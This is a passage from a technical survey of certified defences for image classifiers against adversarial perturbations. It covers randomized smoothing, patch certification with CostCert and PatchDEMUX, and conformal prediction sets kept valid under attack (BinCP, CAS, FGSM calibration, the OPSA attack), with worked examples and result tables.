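An ℓ2 radius gives little protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. Turning five pixels from black to white changes 15 colour values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 3.9.

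Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, use random deletion instead of added noise. Each copy of the image keeps only a random selection of the pixels, so most copies may contain none of the altered ones. For example, if a copy keeps 1,000 of 50,176 pixels, the chance that it includes any of five altered pixels is 9.6%. The attacker can influence only the copies that include an altered pixel. For five altered pixels, certified top-3 accuracy on ImageNet was 69.2% with this method, compared with 9.0% when the 2019 ℓ2 guarantee was converted to the same kind of attack.

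A patch attack changes one connected region of the picture, such as the area under a printed sticker, in any way the attacker likes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, present CostCert, which certifies top-k lists against such attacks. It cuts the picture into overlapping strips and takes the base classifier's vote on each one. A patch can change only the votes from strips it touches.

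In one example from the CostCert paper, "panda" has nine votes, "dog" four and "cat" four, and a patch touches three strips that voted for "panda". Without those votes, "panda" has six. Earlier methods consider the rivals separately, so they allow for "dog" and "cat" each gaining three votes and reaching seven, which would put "panda" third. But the patch controls only three votes in total, and the two rivals together need four to tie with "panda", so CostCert proves that "panda" stays in the top two.

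The table compares the two ways of counting on ImageNet, with the same vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the picture.

| List | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified, rivals separate | Certified, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Top 3 | 84.2% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| Top 5 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 66.4% |

As with smoothing, counting the rival labels together makes no difference when k = 1 but helps more as k grows. CostCert's strips are fixed rather than random, so its guarantee is certain and needs no confidence level.

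### PatchDEMUX: one decision per label

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) protects multi-label classifiers that use a threshold. It treats the classifier as a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label, and applies an existing patch defence to each. The tests use PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the picture so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. PatchCleanser can certify a decision only if the classifier gives the correct answer for every masked copy.

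PatchDEMUX then counts the decisions. Every true label with a certified "yes" is a guaranteed correct report. Every other true label counts as a possible miss, and every absent label without a certified "no" counts as a possible false alarm. This gives

certified precision = guaranteed correct reports / (guaranteed correct reports + possible false alarms)

certified recall = guaranteed correct reports / (guaranteed correct reports + possible misses)

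The actual precision and recall can't be lower than these values under any patch attack of the assumed size.

This count is too pessimistic if the attacker has only one patch. Suppose a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three labels is certified. If a patch can hide the dog or the bicycle only from the bottom left corner, and the people only from near the top, it can't hide all three at once. PatchDEMUX therefore lists the dangerous patch positions for each label and finds the position that threatens the most labels. Here that position threatens two of the three, so certified recall is 1/3 instead of zero.

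Jacob and colleagues tested this on MS COCO with a vision transformer and a patch covering about 2% of each image. They varied the threshold to get different levels of recall.

| Certified recall | Certified precision, labels counted separately | Certified precision, single patch position |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| 75% | 22.7% | 26.4% |

An operator who wants three quarters of the true labels to be safe from removal must therefore accept a weak guarantee against false alarms. Certified average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 44.9% with the single-position count. On unaltered pictures, the defence lowered average precision from 91.1% to 85.3%. Many objects in COCO are small, so a mask can hide the object itself and make certification fail. Larger patches require larger masks, and at a patch size of 32% the certified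 average precision was close to zero.

### A proved rank is not a proved score

Unlike PatchDEMUX, the top-k guarantees don't certify whether a label passes its threshold. In the four-label example, A provably stays in the top three up to a radius of 0.34, but at that radius its vote share may have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. If the operator drops labels with a share below 0.3, A is guaranteed to be reported only up to a radius of 0.26.

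The vote share can also be very different from the classifier's own score. Suppose the base classifier ranks A first on every noisy copy, but always with a softmax score of 0.35. A receives all the votes and has a large certified radius for its rank, but its score is below a threshold of 0.5 even before any attack.

To protect a label on a threshold list, the operator has to bound the score itself. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that covers any score between 0 and 1. If s is a label's average score over the noisy copies and t is the threshold, the average stays above t for every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

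σ · (Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(t))

With σ = 0.5 and an average sigmoid score of 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.90 for a threshold of 0.3. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses this kind of bound with a threshold of 1/2. The operator has to apply the threshold to the average score, because the guarantee does not cover the score of the picture without noise.

### What the guarantees assume and cost

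A certificate for a smoothed classifier does not apply to the base classifier, so an operator who certifies the smoothed version but runs the base classifier to save time gets no guarantee from the certificate.

The guarantee also depends on random sampling. With a 0.1% chance of error per picture, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be false on average. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the label's share is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, this limits the radius for first place to about 1.9, and using ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 2.2.

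According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with up to 100,000 copies of each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, which is almost two minutes per picture.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a guarantee for one kind of perturbation may be nearly useless for another. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to about a third of a colour step, while the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows eight steps.

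Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the picture. Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean pictures with known labels, but a deployed system may receive pictures that have already been attacked. If an attacker has replaced "person" with "cow" using a perturbation larger than the certified radius, the system may issue a valid certificate for "cow". Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend that only trusted users see the certificates.

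### Larger radii and cheaper certificates

Researchers have recently tried to enlarge the radii or reduce the computation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius by assuming a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change. The earlier tightness results still hold, since they apply when only the base classifier's vote shares are known. The paper also improves the confidence limits for classifiers with many labels.

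*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network near the picture to calculate the effect of the noise. It reports certification almost ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise and a radius of 3 in the ℓ1 norm (the total size of all the changes), certified accuracy rose from 29.2% to 81.0%. These radii are only as reliable as the approximation, which ordinary smoothing doesn't need.

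RRISE trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then uses a calibration sample to turn the predictions into radii. This moves most of the computation to a single training run, but the guarantee depends on new pictures being similar to those in the sample. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit may violate that assumption.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that process both images and text. Like the other recent smoothing papers, it mainly concerns keeping a single answer unchanged. Better confidence limits could still enlarge top-k radii, because the 2019 theorem applies to any base classifier and requires only limits on the vote shares.

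## Prediction sets whose threshold allows for an attack

A certified radius applies to one picture, whereas conformal prediction guarantees that, across many pictures, the reported list will contain the true label for at least a chosen share of them, such as 90%. The ordinary way of choosing the threshold provides this guarantee only if nobody attacks, but the operator can lower the threshold far enough to keep the guarantee under any perturbation up to a given size.

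### A threshold from ten pictures

The operator needs a calibration set, which consists of pictures with known labels that the classifier didn't see in training. Suppose there are ten, and the classifier gives their true labels these softmax scores (invented, and sorted from lowest to highest):

0.12, 0.31, 0.38, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97

The operator wants 80% coverage, meaning that the list should contain the true label for 80% of new pictures. With a threshold of 0.38, the list would miss the true label more than 20% of the time, even though eight of the ten true labels reach that threshold. This is because the score of a new picture's true label is equally likely to land in any of 11 places relative to these ten scores, and three of those places are below 0.38. The list would therefore miss the true label 3/11 of the time, or 27%. With a threshold of 0.31, it would miss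 2/11, or 18%.

For n calibration pictures and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the score at place

α(n + 1), rounded down

counting from the lowest. Using n + 1 instead of n is the finite-sample correction. Here 0.2 × 11 is 2.2, which gives the second-lowest score. If the result is zero, the calibration set is too small and the operator has to report every label. A coverage of 90% takes at least 9 pictures, and 95% takes at least 19.

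The prediction set for a new picture contains every label that scores at or above the threshold, and

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

For the desk photograph, the mouse scores 0.56, the keyboard 0.34 and the desk 0.08, so a threshold of 0.31 gives the set "computer mouse, computer keyboard".

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that the guarantee holds however inaccurate the classifier is. A worse classifier gives true labels lower scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger. The guarantee does require exchangeability, which means that the calibration pictures and the new one must be equally likely to have arrived in any order.

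The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a target of 90%, the standard deviation of the actual coverage across calibration sets is three percentage points with 99 calibration pictures and about one point with 999.

### How an attack breaks the guarantee, and the repair

When an attacker raises the keyboard's logit in the desk photograph to 6.0, the mouse's softmax score drops to 0.12 and the prediction set shrinks to "computer keyboard", which removes the true label. Removing a label from a prediction set is therefore the same as pushing its score below a threshold that comes from calibration.

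An attack at prediction time lowers the scores of new pictures but not those of the calibration pictures, so the two groups are no longer exchangeable. Suppose an attack lowers every true label's score by 0.3. A label then needs an original score of at least 0.61 to stay in the set, and only six of the ten calibration scores are that high, so coverage would fall to about 60%. In Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's test on CIFAR-10, very small perturbations brought an ordinary classifier's coverage close to zero.

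To repair the guarantee, the operator needs a proven limit on how far an allowed perturbation can move a score. If no score can move by more than 0.25, a threshold of 0.06 is safe, because a true label that scores at least 0.31 on the unaltered picture still scores at least 0.06 on the altered one. At this threshold, the prediction set for the unaltered desk photograph gains a third label, "desk".

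The limit may differ from picture to picture. The operator can then compute the lowest score each calibration picture could have under attack, and set the threshold from those scores. Alternatively, the operator can keep the original threshold and compare it with the highest score each label could have had before an attack.

### Randomly smoothed conformal prediction

A neural network's scores can change abruptly, so a useful limit is hard to prove. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, solved this by replacing each score with its average over many noisy copies of the picture, as in randomised smoothing. The smoothing limit for vote shares also holds for these averages, so an operator can allow for every ℓ2 perturbation up to size r by lowering their threshold q to

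Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ)

With noise of σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.31 drops to 0.16 for a radius of 0.25 and to 0.07 for a radius of 0.5.

Gendler and colleagues' original method uses averages that an operator can only estimate. It does not allow for the estimation error, so its guarantee is exact only with an unlimited number of copies. Yan, Romano and Weng showed in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), according to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, that correcting for this error makes the sets so large that they contain every label. Yan and colleagues got smaller sets by transforming the scores first. Another 2024 method, CAS, produces tighter limits by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average, but its sets grow quickly with fewer than about 2,000 copies per picture.

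### One certificate for all pictures

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method, BinCP, turns each noisy copy into a yes-or-no result:

1. Choose a share of the copies, such as 60%.
2. For each calibration picture, find the highest score that the true label reaches in at least 60% of the copies.
3. Apply the conformal rule to these scores to get a threshold τ.
4. For a new picture, report every label that reaches τ in enough of the copies.

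Without an attack, "enough" means 60%. To allow for an attack, the operator uses the same formula to lower this share. With σ = 0.5, the share falls to 40% for a radius of 0.25 and to 23% for a radius of 0.5. It is the same for every picture and label, so the operator computes it once, whereas CAS needs a separate calculation for each calibration picture.

BinCP also needs fewer copies, about 150 on CIFAR-10, because confidence limits are tighter for a proportion than for an average of scores. The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a target of 90%, σ = 0.5 and 2,000 copies for each.

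| ℓ2 radius | CAS: coverage | CAS: labels per set | BinCP: coverage | BinCP: labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 95.7% | 2.77 | 94.3% | 2.43 |
| 0.25 | 97.4% | 3.27 | 96.2% | 2.84 |
| 0.50 | 98.7% | 4.22 | 98.0% | 3.52 |
| 0.75 | 99.6% | 5.71 | 98.7% | 4.29 |

Both methods produce sets that contain the true label more often than the target requires, and the excess grows with the radius, because the threshold allows for a worst-case attack. With a target of 95% and a radius of 0.75, CAS returned an average of 9.3 of the ten labels and BinCP returned 5.3. On ImageNet, CAS returned all 1,000 labels even at a target of 90%.

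Less noise gives smaller prediction sets at small radii, but the sets become uninformative sooner as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.06, BinCP's sets averaged 1.48 labels with σ = 0.12 and 2.43 with σ = 0.5. In a test with a different scoring rule, the sets for σ = 0.12 contained all ten labels once the radius reached 0.37.

### A single noisy copy

Even 150 passes through a large network take a long time. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) need only one noisy copy of each picture because they bound the coverage instead of the scores. The same formula gives the lowest coverage that an attack can cause, so the operator sets a higher target to compensate. To keep 90% coverage under attack at σ = 0.5, the target has to be 96.3% for a radius of 0.25 and 98.9% for a radius of 0.5. The higher target requires at least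 88 calibration pictures.

On ImageNet, the sets were about as large as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies. Running a vision transformer on 1,000 pictures took 33 seconds with one copy and 71 minutes with 128.

Using a single noisy copy gives a weaker guarantee than BinCP, though. The guarantee holds only on average over the random noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. With BinCP, a label in the ordinary set for the unaltered picture stays in the robust set under attack, apart from sampling error. The sets from a single copy also vary more from run to run for the same picture.

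Zargarbashi and colleagues extend their method to conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the chance of missing one label. An operator of a multi-label classifier could use it to limit the average share of true labels that the prediction sets leave out.

### Calibrating on attacked pictures

Attacking the calibration pictures too takes less computation. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, ran FGSM on each calibration picture at an assumed strength and took the threshold from the resulting scores. If the real attack is also FGSM at that strength, the calibration and test pictures are exchangeable again. Their theory predicts that coverage falls below the target if the real attack is stronger than assumed and rises above it if the attack is weaker.

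The table shows their results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The target was 90% and the assumed ℓ∞ strength was 8/255. Each row represents a network trained on pictures attacked at a different strength.

| Strength in training | Coverage, real attack 2/255 | Coverage, real attack 8/255 | Coverage, real attack 14/255 | Labels per set at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
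| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

The network without adversarial training behaved as predicted. Its coverage stayed between 88% and 92% when the real attack strength was between 4/255 and 10/255, so the assumed strength doesn't have to be exactly right. Calibrating at 16/255 moved this range of attack strengths to between 13/255 and 18/255.

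For the networks trained at 12/255 and 16/255, the pattern reverses, and the weakest attack removes the most true labels. Qian and Xing state that their results agree with the theory for all models, but the results for these networks don't. This is probably because networks trained on strong FGSM attacks learn to recognise the perturbation itself and then do worse on pictures that have little of it. An operator who uses such a network to prepare for the strongest plausible attack could lose about 30% of the true labels to an attack a quarter as strong.

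Calibration with FGSM also doesn't protect against a better attack of the same size, which may lower the scores further. Smoothing covers every attack within its ℓ2 radius, but in preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that Gendler and colleagues' method didn't keep its coverage under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. An attack of that size can reach an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 on CIFAR-100 images.

### Attacks that make the sets longer

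An attacker may prefer to make the sets too long to be useful. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack for this, called OPSA. With z for the logits, y for the true label and T for a temperature, it maximises

Σₖ sigmoid((zₖ − z_y) / T)

Each term is close to 1 if label k scores well above the true label and close to 0 if it scores well below. The sum is so a smooth approximation to the number of labels that outrank the true one. Maximising it pushes the true label down the ranking, and the attacker can do this without knowing the threshold.

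Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration and test images in the same way, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This preserves exchangeability, so coverage stayed near 90% and the attack made the prediction sets larger instead. The table gives the average number of labels per set for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. TRADES and MART are established forms of adversarial training, and OPSA-AT is the paper's own defence, which trains on OPSA's perturbations and penalises large sets.

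| Training | Unaltered | PGD | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.06 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.46 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| OPSA-AT | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

Prediction sets under OPSA are at most 4% larger than under PGD, an ordinary top-label attack, so attacking set size directly adds little. The OPSA-AT defence does better than the other defences tested, but its lead almost disappears on CIFAR-100. Its sets on that dataset averaged 32.1 labels under OPSA, compared with 32.3 for TRADES. Under PGD, TRADES had the smaller sets, averaging 32.1 labels compared with 33.9 for OPSA-AT.

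If an operator calibrated on unaltered pictures instead, the threshold would not change, so the same perturbations would probably remove true labels from the prediction sets.

### Coverage without useful sets

Reporting nine of the ten CIFAR-10 labels at random gives 90% coverage. Qian and Xing's network without adversarial training did little better. Its sets averaged 7.97 labels at 89.3% coverage, about one fewer than guessing would need. When they calibrated and attacked at 16/255, the sets averaged 8.56 labels at 89.6% coverage, only 0.4 fewer than guessing. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) similarly calls the sets from Gendler and colleagues' method overly conservative. BinCP's sets are more useful, ruling out more than six of the ten labels on average at a radius of 0.5.

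The average set size can also mislead. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare two systems for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. One returns a single label for half the pictures and all 1,000 for the rest, an average of about 500. The other always returns 100. The second has the smaller average but is never very useful, so they also report how many sets have fewer than five labels.

Average coverage can hide a complete failure on one class. If ten classes are equally common, a system that always covers nine of them and never covers "person" has 90% coverage. An attacker who only wants to hide people would succeed every time without violating a 90% coverage guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes this limit in its own method, which uses conformal calibration to reduce the passes needed per robustness certificate from 1,950 to one. The method limits the average rate at which it approves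 predictions changed by an attack, but not the rate for a particular picture, class or subgroup.

The operator can set a separate conformal threshold for each class. For 90% coverage, this takes at least nine calibration pictures per class, or 9,000 for ImageNet, and many more for stable coverage. BinCP's lowered share of copies doesn't depend on the class, so it should work with separate thresholds too.

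*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested language models under pressure from other models' answers. Coverage fell most for questions where the correct answer had scored just above the threshold, and calibrating a separate threshold for each model was not enough to restore coverage.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, give a different method for predictions made one after another. It adjusts the threshold as the true labels become known, so it suits systems that receive those labels soon after each prediction. It reaches the target coverage even if an attacker chooses the data.
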